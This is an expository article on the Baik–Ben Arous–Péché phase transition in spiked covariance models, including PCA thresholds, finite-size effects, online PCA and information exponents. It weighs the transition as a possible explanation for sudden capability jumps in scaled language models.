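# The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché phase transition as a model for sudden capability gains in scaled AI systems

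## What is a BBP transition, what is a capability jump, and why compare them?

The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition is a theorem in random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers. It concerns the search for a weak pattern in noisy data with many dimensions. The standard search method returns a direction unrelated to the pattern until the pattern reaches a critical strength, after which the direction begins to line up with it. Since the early 2020s, machine-learning researchers have reported capability jumps, in which large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, fail at a task over a wide range of sizes and then succeed at a larger size. Both appear on a graph as a curve that stays flat and then rises. Whether the theorem explains the reports is harder to say, because such a curve can have many causes, some of them in the test rather than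 the model.

### A stretched cloud of points

A dataset of n samples can be pictured as a cloud of n points in d-dimensional space. If the data are pure noise, the cloud is a round ball. If the ball is then stretched slightly along one unknown direction, an analyst might spot that direction by eye in two dimensions, but would have to search for it computationally in a thousand.

The usual tool is the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the cloud is longest. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this eigenvector as its estimate of the hidden direction. The overlap R measures the accuracy of the estimate as the absolute cosine of the angle between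 the estimated and true directions, so 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, writes each sample as **x** = u**v** + σ**ξ**, where **v** is the hidden direction, u is a random number that changes from sample to sample, and **ξ** is Gaussian noise of level σ. The spike strength, s, is the extra variance along the hidden direction. If the noise variance is 1, the true variance is 1 + s along that direction and 1 along every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model.

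The analyst has only the covariance matrix computed from the samples, not the true one. When d is not tiny compared with n, even samples from a perfectly round distribution form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, for example, the aspect ratio c = d/n is 0.25. Pure noise has a true variance of 1 in every direction, but its sample eigenvalues spread over a continuous band, called the bulk, from 0.25 to 2.25. If one direction had a true variance of 1.4, its sample eigenvalue would not stand out from the bulk.

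The BBP result gives the exact strength at which a stretch begins to show in the largest sample eigenvalue and its eigenvector. Suppose d and n grow together with c fixed. If s is below √c (0.5 in the example), the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk and its eigenvector has zero overlap with the hidden direction. If s is above √c, the largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk and the overlap is positive. The overlap rises continuously from zero, so the transition is a kink rather than a jump. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché 2008; published in the *Annals of Probability* in 2005) proved the eigenvalue part for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same critical value for real data. The overlap formula is in Nadler's paper, which notes that physicists had already found the effect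 and named it "retarded learning". *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) extended both parts to a much wider class of random matrices. The model is now a textbook case. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) uses it to show that PCA can fail even when the data are Gaussian.

We can cross the threshold by strengthening the spike or by adding data, since a larger n lowers c. With s = 0.4 in 1,000 dimensions, the limiting theory gives an overlap of zero for 4,000 samples and about 0.55 for 10,000. The second route invites a comparison with language models, whose developers have spent years adding data.

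### Jumps in what language models can do

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of a sudden gain. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to a critical scale and then rises well above that level. Scale means either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

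A "capability jump" occurs when a score stays near chance and then rises steeply. The term is plainer and less loaded than "emergence", and it leaves open what happens inside the model. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that emergence in physics and biology means a new and simpler description of a system and does not require anything to happen abruptly.

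One case Wei and colleagues collected is arithmetic, specifically adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA improved at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On three-digit addition alone, Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accounts differ on where the rise begins. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post about the same work, describes the addition curve as flat up to 13 billion parameters.

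The other case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes, which used around 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. The GPT-3 team suspected that the model's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested trying a different architecture. Google then scaled its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the score rose clearly above chance without such a redesign. This case is the more worrying of the two for forecasting capabilities, because competent researchers drew the wrong conclusion from flat scores.

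Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) now puts frontier systems at or above human level on SuperGLUE, the suite of language tests that includes Word in Context. It also puts them at or above human level on MMLU, a 57-subject exam that Wei and colleagues also listed as a jump. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Developers have since lost interest in MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no score for it in the reports on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. As for arithmetic, Kaliaperumal records that Claude Opus 5 scored full marks (42 out of 42) on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The old curves still matter because they record how these abilities appeared.

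### Why the jumps are puzzling

During training, a language model adjusts its parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Unlike the task scores, the loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, usually following a power law. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and Wei and colleagues note that these curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. So the models get steadily better at predicting text over the same range of sizes in which their arithmetic scores stay flat.

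The steady improvement appears even on the tasks that show jumps. Wei and colleagues took six of these tasks and measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the score. The loss was already falling at small scales, where the score had not changed. One reading is that the model improves gradually but its progress doesn't show in the score. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested because the choice of metric may produce it. Another reading is that the model lacks some internal ingredient until it reaches a threshold, and then acquires it.

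A BBP transition would be a precise version of the second reading. As the number of samples grows smoothly, its output stays at exactly zero until a threshold, then becomes nonzero. Wei and colleagues called the pattern a "phase transition", but only as a description. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) likewise treats the resemblance to physics as an analogy. BBP is attractive as a model because it comes with formulas, so its predictions can be tested and shown to be wrong.

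A more direct reason for the comparison is that Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, propose that neural networks form useful internal representations through BBP transitions. In their account, a network starts with random weights, whose eigenvalues form a bulk, and training adds a signal in only a few directions. When the signal is strong enough relative to the randomness, an eigenvalue detaches from the bulk and its eigenvector aligns with what the network has to learn. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) defines a "BBP time" as the first moment at which an outlier leaves the bulk. Both works follow a network through training, but the capability jumps of Wei and colleagues appear across separately trained models of different sizes, so connecting the two requires a further argument. The noise in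 Park and colleagues' basic model also comes from the random starting weights, whereas in the spiked covariance model it comes from having too few samples.

### The proposed correspondence

Carried over to language models, the comparison pairs off four quantities:

- **Spike strength** corresponds to how strongly a skill shows in the training data. Grammar leaves its mark on nearly every sentence, while three-digit addition is rare and its pattern is faint.
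- **The number of samples** corresponds to the amount of training data.
- **Overlap** corresponds to how well the network represents the skill internally.
- **The task score** corresponds to some function of the overlap, equal to chance when the overlap is zero.

Model size is missing from this list, even though it is what varies in the classic plots. Wei and colleagues point out that many model families, including GPT-3, used the same number of training examples for every size. GPT-3's improvement on addition between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters therefore happened with no increase in n. The number of parameters can't take the place of d either, because more dimensions make the spike harder to find in the BBP formula, whereas larger models did better. The comparison therefore needs an extra assumption, for instance that a larger network gets more signal out of each example and so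 faces a stronger effective spike. This may well be true, but it isn't part of the theorem.

### Two effects that share a name

People use "finite-sample effect" for two largely unrelated things. The first is finite-size rounding, which occurs because the BBP threshold is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite d and n. Nadler shows that when d and n are finite, there is no fixed transition point, only a growing probability of losing the hidden direction. In one of Nadler's simulations, with 200 dimensions and 50 samples, the top eigenvector stopped aligning with the signal when the noise level reached about 1.85, whereas the limiting formula puts the threshold near 1.98. In another, with 600 dimensions, the overlap rose as samples accumulated, collapsed briefly at 77 samples when a noise eigenvalue overtook the signal, and then recovered to about 0.5. Any single data set can show an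 abrupt change, but its location varies between data sets, so the average over many is a smooth curve. Baik and colleagues show that the critical window in spike strength, where this smoothing occurs, shrinks as n^(−1/3), so a thousand times more samples at the same aspect ratio make it ten times narrower.

Evaluation noise is the error in measuring what a model can do. It comes from short tests, few models and few training runs, and it would exist even if the model's ability changed in a sharp step. In an example from Kaliaperumal, a model solved 58 of 100 grade-school maths problems with one method of answering and 62 with another. A significance test gave p = 0.48, which means a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the methods were equally good.

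A longer test reduces evaluation noise but not the rounding, which is a property of the learning problem. The two overlap in the effect of random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make one training run differ from another. Close to a threshold, two runs of the same size can end with very different abilities, and an experimenter who trains one model per size will see only one of the outcomes.

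### What would count as an explanation

Almost any model with a threshold can fit a curve that is flat and then rises, if we choose the threshold after seeing the data. To explain a capability jump, the BBP model has to predict where the jump occurs, how wide it is and what shape it has.

The location of the jump must be predicted from a spike strength and an aspect ratio measured without looking at the task score. The formulas also give the width. With a weak spike and a fixed number of dimensions, the overlap reaches about 0.7 at twice the critical number of samples and 0.9 at a little over five times that number, though finite-size effects also smooth the transition. The curve should stay flat, turn sharply upward, climb fastest at the start and then level off, unlike the symmetrical S that many other explanations would give. But the score is only some function of the overlap, and a freely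 chosen function could give the curve nearly any shape, so the function must also be fixed in advance.

The classic plots provide little data for a test like this. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM's rise on Word in Context falls in a roughly tenfold gap in compute. A kink, a gentle slope or a true jump would fit in either gap.

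## How does the BBP threshold work, and how abrupt is it?

The kink in the BBP overlap curve comes from a change in which of two eigenvalues is larger, the one that the hidden direction would produce or the largest one that noise produces by itself.

### What noise produces by itself

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, describes the bulk that pure noise of variance 1 produces. The bulk runs from a = (1 − √c)² to b = (1 + √c)², where c = d/n, and the density of eigenvalues at a point x inside it is

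√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx).

The bulk of the eigenvalues runs from 0.81 to 1.21 with a hundred samples per dimension, and from 0 to 4 with one. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, the samples can't span the space, and a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, where c is the ratio of dimensions to samples.

As d and n grow, the largest noise eigenvalue converges to the bulk's upper edge, (1 + √c)². An eigenvalue well outside the bulk is therefore a sign that the data are not just equal, independent noise, as Baik and Silverstein (2004) point out in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. Adding a spike along one direction can move only the largest eigenvalue, because one direction among thousands can't change the density of the bulk.

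### The formulas

Put in terms of data, the threshold s = √c is n/d = 1/s² samples per dimension. Below it the overlap is zero. Above it, in the limit of large d and n:

- The largest eigenvalue is an outlier at (1 + s)(1 + c/s).
- The squared overlap is R² = (1 − c/s²)/(1 + c/s).

Faint patterns need a lot of data to cross the threshold, because a spike half as strong needs four times as much. A spike of 0.1 needs 100 samples per dimension before PCA finds any trace of it, and a spike of 0.01 needs 10,000.

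The overlap formula is simpler if x is the number of samples divided by the number at the threshold. Then R² = (x − 1)/(x + s). When s is small, this is close to 1 − 1/x, so all weak spikes follow nearly the same curve and differ only in how much data they need to reach the threshold. This is useful for testing the model, because there is little freedom in the shape of the curve until the overlap is converted into a task score.

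### Why a weak spike disappears

Baik and colleagues proved that the threshold exists, but they said the critical value came from "a detail of computations" and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. Nadler later gave an intuitive explanation, first with a rough estimate and then with an exact calculation.

The rough estimate treats the noise as a small disturbance of the signal. To a first approximation, the signal produces an eigenvalue of 1 + s + c, while the noise on its own produces one of (1 + √c)², or 1 + 2√c + c. These are equal when s = 2√c, and for weaker signals the largest eigenvalue comes from the noise. The estimated threshold is correctly proportional to √c, but it is twice the true value.

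The exact calculation adds the chance correlations between signal and noise. Nadler chooses coordinates so that the first axis is the hidden direction and the other axes are the eigenvectors of the noise in the remaining dimensions. The covariance matrix then has a simple form called an arrowhead. Its corner entry is the variance along the hidden direction, the rest of its diagonal holds the noise eigenvalues, and its first row and column hold the correlations between the hidden direction and each noise direction. All other entries are zero. Each correlation is tiny, but there are d − 1 of them, and together they push the signal's eigenvalue up, away from the noise eigenvalues below it. The signal's eigenvalue λ has to satisfy

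λ − (1 + s) = c(1 + s) × the average of μ/(λ − μ) over the bulk,

where μ runs over the noise eigenvalues. The left side is the distance from the true variance to the observed eigenvalue, and the right side is the total push. Solving for λ gives the outlier formula. Written out, it is 1 + s + c + c/s, so the rough estimate was missing the last term. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the rough estimate gives 1.75, well short of the bulk edge at 2.25, and the missing term of 0.5 makes up the difference exactly.

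If s is less than √c, the equation has no solution above the bulk edge. The variance along the hidden direction is still there, but it is spread over many eigenvectors, none of which points noticeably towards that direction.

The same matrix gives the overlap:

R² = 1 / (1 + c(1 + s) × the average of μ/(λ − μ)² over the bulk).

The transition is a kink because of the shape of the noise bulk, whose density falls to zero like a square root at its edge. As λ comes down to the edge, the average of μ/(λ − μ) stays finite because so few eigenvalues are close by, so the threshold lies at a positive spike strength. The average of μ/(λ − μ)² grows without limit because its denominator is squared, so the overlap R² falls to zero. If the bulk thinned out fast enough at its edge, the second average would stay finite too, and the overlap would start above zero.

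Nadler notes that in 1956, long before the threshold was known, Lawley published a formula for the average sample eigenvalue when the number of dimensions is fixed and the number of samples grows. Its first two terms, applied to a single spike, give the outlier position, but they don't show where the outlier disappears. For a fixed c, the expression (1 + s)(1 + c/s) falls as s falls until it touches the bulk edge at s = √c, and then it rises again. The rising part has no meaning, because a weaker spike can't produce a larger eigenvalue.

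The value √c also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Nadler calculates how the threshold changes when the noise variances differ. If the dimensions far outnumber the samples and the standard deviation of the noise variances is half their mean, the threshold rises by about 12%, so crossing it takes about 25% more data. Real data, probably including text, seldom have equal noise in all directions. Predicting where a language model's skill would appear would therefore require measuring the noise as well as the signal.

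### A worked example

For a spike of 0.5, the threshold is 1/0.5² = 4 samples per dimension, and the overlap formula reduces to R² = (n/d − 4)/(n/d + 2).

| Samples per dimension | Bulk edge | Outlier | Squared overlap R² | Overlap R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.914 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.250 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.094 | 2.100 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.832 | 1.875 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.563 | 1.688 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
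| 40 | 1.341 | 1.575 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 1.103 | 1.508 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

The squared overlap rises by 0.14 between 4 and 5 samples per dimension, but by only 0.13 between 40 and 400. It reaches 0.5 at 10 samples per dimension and 0.9 at 58, which is more than fourteen times the critical amount of 4. The squared overlap falls short of 1 by 6/(n/d + 2), where n/d is the number of samples per dimension, so when n/d is large, doubling the data roughly halves the remaining error.

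Adding finer rows to this table would not reveal a jump. With 1% more data than the critical amount, the squared overlap R² is 0.007. The onset looks sharper in R, which is already 0.08 at that point, because R grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold and so has infinite slope there. Buhot and Gordon derived this square-root growth for a broad family of such problems in *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning* (1997). Whether the onset looks gentle or steep therefore depends partly on whether a task score follows R or R².

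How abrupt the transition looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Capability plots usually show scale logarithmically, so each factor of ten takes up the same width. Suppose a plot of our example covered four factors of ten, from 0.04 to 400 samples per dimension. The curve would be flat for the first half, climb to 0.86 within the next factor of ten, and then level off. If the plot included only one model per factor of ten, the climb would look like a jump.

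The eigenvalue is a poor guide to when the transition has happened. The gap between the outlier and the bulk edge is (s − √c)²/s, so it opens slowly. At 5 samples per dimension, the eigenvector already has an overlap of 0.38 with the hidden direction, but the outlier is only 0.006 above the edge. With 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 samples, the scaling in Baik and colleagues' theorem implies that the largest noise eigenvalue varies by about 0.007 between data sets, so somebody who looked only at the eigenvalues would see nothing unusual. Researchers who date a transition in a neural network by the first visible outlier may well date it too late.

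### What happens with finite data

Well away from the threshold, the limiting formulas are accurate even at modest sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated data with half as many dimensions as samples and three spikes. Two spikes had strengths of 2 and 3, and the third was negative, with a variance of only 0.1 along its direction. The threshold for positive spikes is then 0.71, and the theory predicts their outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. The simulations gave 3.78 and 4.59 with 1,000 dimensions, and 3.55 and 4.66 with 100. With 1,000 dimensions, the negative spike also produced an outlier below the bulk at 0.044, as predicted. Using random values of +1 and −1 instead of Gaussian values gave 3.76 and 4.67 for the positive spikes with 1,000 dimensions. Each outlier's position followed the formula for its own spike, regardless of the other spikes. Their theorem guarantees this for any fixed number of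 spikes, and the same independence would be necessary for each of a language model's many separate skills to have its own threshold.

Close to the threshold the limiting formulas break down. The critical window that Baik and colleagues derived covers values of s within about

(1 + γ)^(2/3) / (γ n^(1/3))

of √c, where γ = √(n/d). At 4 samples per dimension γ is 2, and the width comes to 1.04/n^(1/3). For n = 1,000, which means 250 dimensions, that is about 0.10. Spikes between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 are then neither clearly below the threshold of 0.5 nor clearly above it. For n = 1,000,000 the width is about 0.01.

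In samples per dimension, the window for a spike of exactly 0.5 runs from about 2.8 to 6.3 in the smaller case and from about 3.8 to 4.2 in the larger. These limits are approximate, and the proof behind them is for complex-valued data, although Baik and colleagues expected the same scaling for real data. With a trillion samples at the same aspect ratio, the width would be about 0.0001. So if the samples in the formula correspond to a language model's training data, finite size can't explain a capability that emerges gradually over a wide range of scales.

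The fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue also change within the window. Below the threshold, they shrink as n^(−2/3) and follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of pure noise. Above it, they shrink only as n^(−1/2) and, for a single spike, follow a normal distribution, like the error in a variance estimated from n samples. The original theorem was mainly about this change, and it introduced a new set of distributions for spikes exactly at the threshold.

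The formulas also help explain the abrupt changes in single data sets, which Nadler calls a "loss of tracking". The 600-dimensional simulation described earlier had a spike strength of 4, which puts the limiting threshold at 37.5 samples. The collapse came at 77 samples, about twice that number. There, the outlier eigenvalue should be near 14.7 and the bulk edge near 14.4, close enough for chance to reverse their order. When the two eigenvalues swap places, PCA returns a noise eigenvector, which points in a random direction, and the eigenvector that follows the signal drops to second place.

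The probability of such a swap falls quickly as the noise level σ decreases, roughly as exp(−C/σ²), where C depends on the signal and the size of the data set. When the signal is weak, swaps are common enough that Nadler warns against the bootstrap, a standard method of estimating errors by redrawing samples from the same data, because some redrawn sets will yield only a noise direction.

This is the closest the plain BBP model comes to a true jump, and it happens because PCA keeps only the top eigenvector. Capability jumps of this kind would appear as different results across random seeds.

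### From retarded learning to the BBP theorem

Physicists studying neural networks found the threshold about a decade before the theorem was proved. Biehl and Mietzner, and Watkin and Nadal, derived it in the early 1990s with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that averages over random data but usually doesn't give a proof. Watkin and Nadal called the effect retarded learning, because learning doesn't start until the number of samples per dimension passes a critical value.

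Buhot and Gordon consider data that are ordinary noise in every direction but one, where they allow any distribution. Whether there is a threshold depends on that distribution. If the data's average along the hidden direction isn't zero, there is no threshold. Learning starts with the first samples, and the overlap grows as the average multiplied by √(n/d). Retarded learning appears only when the data lie evenly on both sides of zero. Averaging the samples then reveals nothing about the direction, so the learner has to rely on the variance or on something subtler. In some of the subtler cases, where the data form narrow clusters, the overlap can jump.

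In the comparison with language models, a skill would likewise have a BBP threshold only if no simple average over the training text revealed it. Otherwise, the skill would improve gradually from the start.

In 2001, Herschkowitz and Opper's *Retarded Learning* made the effect rigorous. It compared the best possible learner, which uses Bayes' rule and knows the form of the distribution, with a trivial one that assumes there is no hidden direction. For Gaussian data whose variance along the hidden direction is 1 + A, it proved that with up to 1/A² samples per dimension, the best learner does no better, to leading order, than the trivial one. This limit is the BBP threshold, with A in place of s.

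They also simulated a simpler learner that always uses its single best guess at the direction. The data had 100 dimensions and A = −0.5, so the cloud was squashed along the hidden direction instead of stretched. The threshold is again 4 samples per dimension. The simple learner began to improve at about that point, but its predictions stayed worse than the trivial learner's until about 7.5 samples per dimension, because a partly correct direction did more harm than no direction. A performance measure can therefore start to show a benefit well after the transition, here at nearly twice the critical amount of data.

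Johnstone proposed the spiked covariance model in 2001, after noticing that a few sample eigenvalues in some data sets stood apart from the rest. One example was a set of 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each measured at 256 points. Baik and colleagues took up Johnstone's question of how large a true eigenvalue has to be before it shows in the sample. Their theorem assumes complex-valued Gaussian data and at least as many samples as dimensions. They restricted it to complex data because their proof uses an exact formula for an integral over rotations, and nobody knew an equivalent formula for real-valued data.

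Others removed the restrictions within a few years. Baik and Silverstein established the threshold and the outlier position for real and complex data, for every aspect ratio, and for non-Gaussian values with a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails. Paul independently obtained the outlier positions for real Gaussian data with more samples than dimensions, and showed that the fluctuations of an outlier from a single spike follow a bell curve. *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) studied the fluctuations outside the complex Gaussian case. The extension to non-Gaussian data matters most for machine learning, where hardly any data is Gaussian.

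### Can a better method beat the threshold?

Neural networks don't run PCA on their training data, so if the threshold were only a weakness of PCA, we could infer little from it about what a network can learn. Herschkowitz and Opper's bound suggests that the limit comes from the data, at least when the learner knows nothing about the hidden direction in advance. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) examines the case where the learner has some prior knowledge of that direction.

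They ask whether any test, with no limit on computing time, can tell spiked data from pure noise with an error rate that goes to zero. Their argument starts from two directions drawn independently at random from the set of possible hidden directions. Let t be the cosine of the angle between them. If the average of

(1 − s²t²)^(−n/2)

stays bounded as the data set grows, no such test exists. When the hidden direction could be anything, t is about g/√d, where g is a standard bell-curve variable. For small t, the expression is then close to exp((n/d)s²g²/2). The average of that is finite only if (n/d)s² is less than 1, or in other words if s is below √c. The BBP threshold thus comes out of a calculation that never mentions eigenvalues. The full proof needs extra care with the rare cases in which the two directions nearly coincide.

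The threshold is therefore a real limit when the hidden direction could be anything. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin showed this for positive spikes in 2013, and Perry and colleagues extended it to negative spikes, where the variance along the hidden direction is smaller than elsewhere. For positive spikes, the same threshold applies even if the learner knows that every coordinate of the direction has the same size and only the signs are unknown. In most of these cases, the same calculation also rules out recovering any part of the direction. Weaker tests that only do better than guessing still exist below the threshold.

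Prior knowledge lowers the threshold in other cases. When the hidden direction is made of unknown plus and minus signs and the spike is below about −0.84, so that the cloud is nearly flat along that direction, an exhaustive search over all possible directions succeeds where PCA fails. *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors*, an earlier physics calculation, gives a similar result. At a strength of 0.85, it puts the transition for this kind of direction at 1.27 samples per dimension, compared with 1.38 from the usual formula.

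Sparsity is the more relevant case for machine learning. A direction is sparse if most of its coordinates are zero, as would happen if a skill depended on only a few of the many things a model could attend to. Perry and colleagues show that exhaustive search beats PCA if the direction is sparse enough. This advantage disappears for strong spikes, however sparse the direction, because PCA can detect a strong spike from very few samples per dimension, and any fewer would not contain enough information for any method.

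Exhaustive search is impractical because in 100 dimensions there are about 10³⁰ combinations of signs to try. Perry and colleagues note that in several of the settings where PCA falls short, the only known tests that beat it are also computationally impractical. Training a network is a practical procedure, so for positive spikes the BBP threshold may still be roughly the right limit in these settings. Methods that see each sample only once, such as online PCA, face further limits.

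The type of noise also matters. For a related model, where the data form a symmetric matrix of pairwise measurements, Perry and colleagues prove that PCA is suboptimal whenever the noise isn't Gaussian, apart from some technical exceptions. Applying a suitable function to each entry before running PCA lowers the threshold and takes very little computation. A network that transforms its inputs nonlinearly might benefit similarly.

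Other methods can improve on PCA more above the threshold than below it. When the hidden direction has known structure, PCA's estimate is less accurate than the best possible one. A family of algorithms called approximate message passing typically has the same threshold as PCA but estimates the hidden direction more accurately above it. A learner that exploits structure could therefore start improving at the same point as PCA and improve faster, so the BBP model predicts where a skill appears more reliably than how quickly it then improves.

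## Do other versions of signal recovery produce a true jump?

In online PCA, which uses each sample only once, the overlap jumps at the threshold, at least in the limit of many dimensions. This threshold comes later than in ordinary PCA, which computes its answer from the whole data set at once. Online PCA is closer to how neural networks learn, because they train on one small batch of samples after another, and large language models use most of their training text only once. Jumps also occur when the signal is more complicated than a stretch along one direction, or when the noise has an unusual spectrum.

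### PCA one sample at a time

The most popular online method is Oja's algorithm, which dates from 1982. It stores only its current estimate of the hidden direction, a vector **v** of length 1 that starts out random. For each new sample **x**, it computes

**v** + (δ/d)(**x**·**v**)**x**

and rescales the result to length 1. Here δ is the step size, and **x**·**v** measures how far the sample lies along the current estimate. Each sample pulls the estimate towards itself, or towards its mirror image if **x**·**v** is negative. Samples tend to lie a little further out along the hidden direction than along any other, so over many steps the pulls add up in that direction.

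Dey (2026), in *The Phase Transition in Online PCA...*, works out how the overlap R changes. On average, each sample adds about

(αR − βR³)/d, with α = δ(s − δ/2) and β = δs(1 + δ/2).

A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden one, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. At that size the cubic term is negligible, and R grows like compound interest, by a factor of e^α for every d samples. It has to grow by a factor of about √d before it is noticeable, and this takes (log d)/(2α) samples per dimension, using natural logarithms. The threshold is therefore at

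n/(d log d) = 1/(δ(2s − δ)).

As R increases, the cubic term slows its growth and stops it at R* = √(α/β). Dey proves that if n/(d log d) stays fixed while d grows, the overlap tends to 0 below the threshold and to R* above it. More data do not raise this plateau, because with a fixed step size each new sample disturbs the estimate as much as the last. A smaller step size raises the plateau but lengthens the wait before the overlap rises. The table gives the plateau and the wait for a spike of 0.5 in 10,000 dimensions.

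| Step size δ | Samples per dimension at the threshold | Plateau overlap R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 470 | 0.985 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 102 | 0.26 |
| above 1 | never | 0 |

On the same data, ordinary PCA starts to recover the signal at only 4 samples per dimension. Its overlap reaches 0.85 at 20 samples per dimension and 0.95 by 58, where Oja's algorithm with a step size of 0.2 is just starting to recover the signal. Oja's algorithm starts soonest when its step size δ equals s. Its threshold is then (log d)/s² samples per dimension, which is the BBP value multiplied by log d. Dey finds this coincidence curious and offers no deeper reason for it.

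Dey's analysis keeps the step size constant. Language model developers usually lower it during training, so I expect the long wait to carry over to language models more readily than the permanent plateau.

### How sudden is the online jump?

The jump is sharp only if we measure data in units of d log d. In samples per dimension, the rise happens later as d grows, but its width stays fixed. With a spike of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, Dey's formulas imply that a run takes about 38 samples per dimension to climb from 10% to 90% of its plateau. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical run makes this climb between about 30 and 68 samples per dimension, a factor of 2.3 in data. PCA covers the same range of overlaps over a factor of 3.1, so the online version is only slightly more abrupt. In a million dimensions, the online version's factor falls to 1.6. The relative width shrinks as 1/log d, too slowly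 for any realistic system to get close to a vertical step.

Near the threshold, the result depends on luck. Suppose a run stops η samples per dimension past the critical number, or short of it if η is negative. Its overlap is then

R*|G|e^(αη) / √(R*⁴ + G²e^(2αη)),

where G is a random draw from a standard bell curve. Exactly at the threshold in the example, half of all runs have an overlap between 0.34 and 0.72, and the other half fall outside that range. The value of G shifts a run earlier or later without changing the shape of its curve. A run at the lucky quartile is about 16 samples per dimension ahead of one at the unlucky quartile.

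Dey's proof also shows where this luck comes from. In the example, about 73% of the variance comes from the random starting direction and 27% from noise in the samples. A new random seed would therefore change most of the luck, even with the same data in the same order. The unlucky runs still reach the same plateau with a little more data.

Dey checked the theory with 100 simulated runs at each setting, in up to 10,000 dimensions. The median curves levelled off at the predicted plateaus, and they rose closer to the predicted threshold as the number of dimensions increased. Even with a fairly strong spike of 1, the threshold in the largest simulations was 484,755 samples at a step size of 0.1.

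### The information exponent

Online PCA is one case of a more general rule from *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, adjusts the parameters after each sample to lower the loss on that sample. The paper considers problems with a single hidden direction, where the average loss depends only on the overlap R. A random start has R close to zero, so the shape of the loss near zero matters. If we write the average loss as a constant plus powers of R, the information exponent k is the lowest power that appears.

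SGD follows the slope of the loss, so a loss that begins with R^k pushes the overlap up at a rate proportional to R^(k−1). The smaller the overlap and the higher the exponent, the weaker the push:

- **k = 1:** The push doesn't depend on the overlap, and learning takes about d samples.
- **k = 2:** The push is proportional to the overlap, and learning takes about d log d samples. Online PCA belongs here.
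- **k = 3 or more:** The push almost vanishes at a random start, and learning takes about d^(k−1) samples.

These counts are correct up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed step size and no noise, the last count would be only d^(k/2), but a smaller step size is needed to keep random errors from swamping such a weak push.

A small change in the task can change the exponent. Ben Arous and colleagues consider a one-unit network that has to learn a hidden direction. For each input, the network is given f(x), where f is a known function and x is the input's position along that direction. If f(x) = x³, the exponent is 1, because x³ is correlated with x. When the inputs follow a standard bell curve, subtracting 3x removes that correlation exactly, and x³ − 3x is also uncorrelated with x², so its exponent is 3. In 10,000 dimensions, this raises the number of samples needed from the order of ten thousand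 to the order of a hundred million.

An ordinary skill such as three-digit addition can, like x³ − 3x, lack the simple correlations that make learning start at once. If the digits are random, knowing the last digit of one number doesn't help you predict the last digit of the sum, which depends on both numbers together. A learner looking for correlations between single digits and the last digit of the sum would find none. Addition still has no known information exponent in a language model, because the theory assumes Gaussian inputs and one hidden direction.

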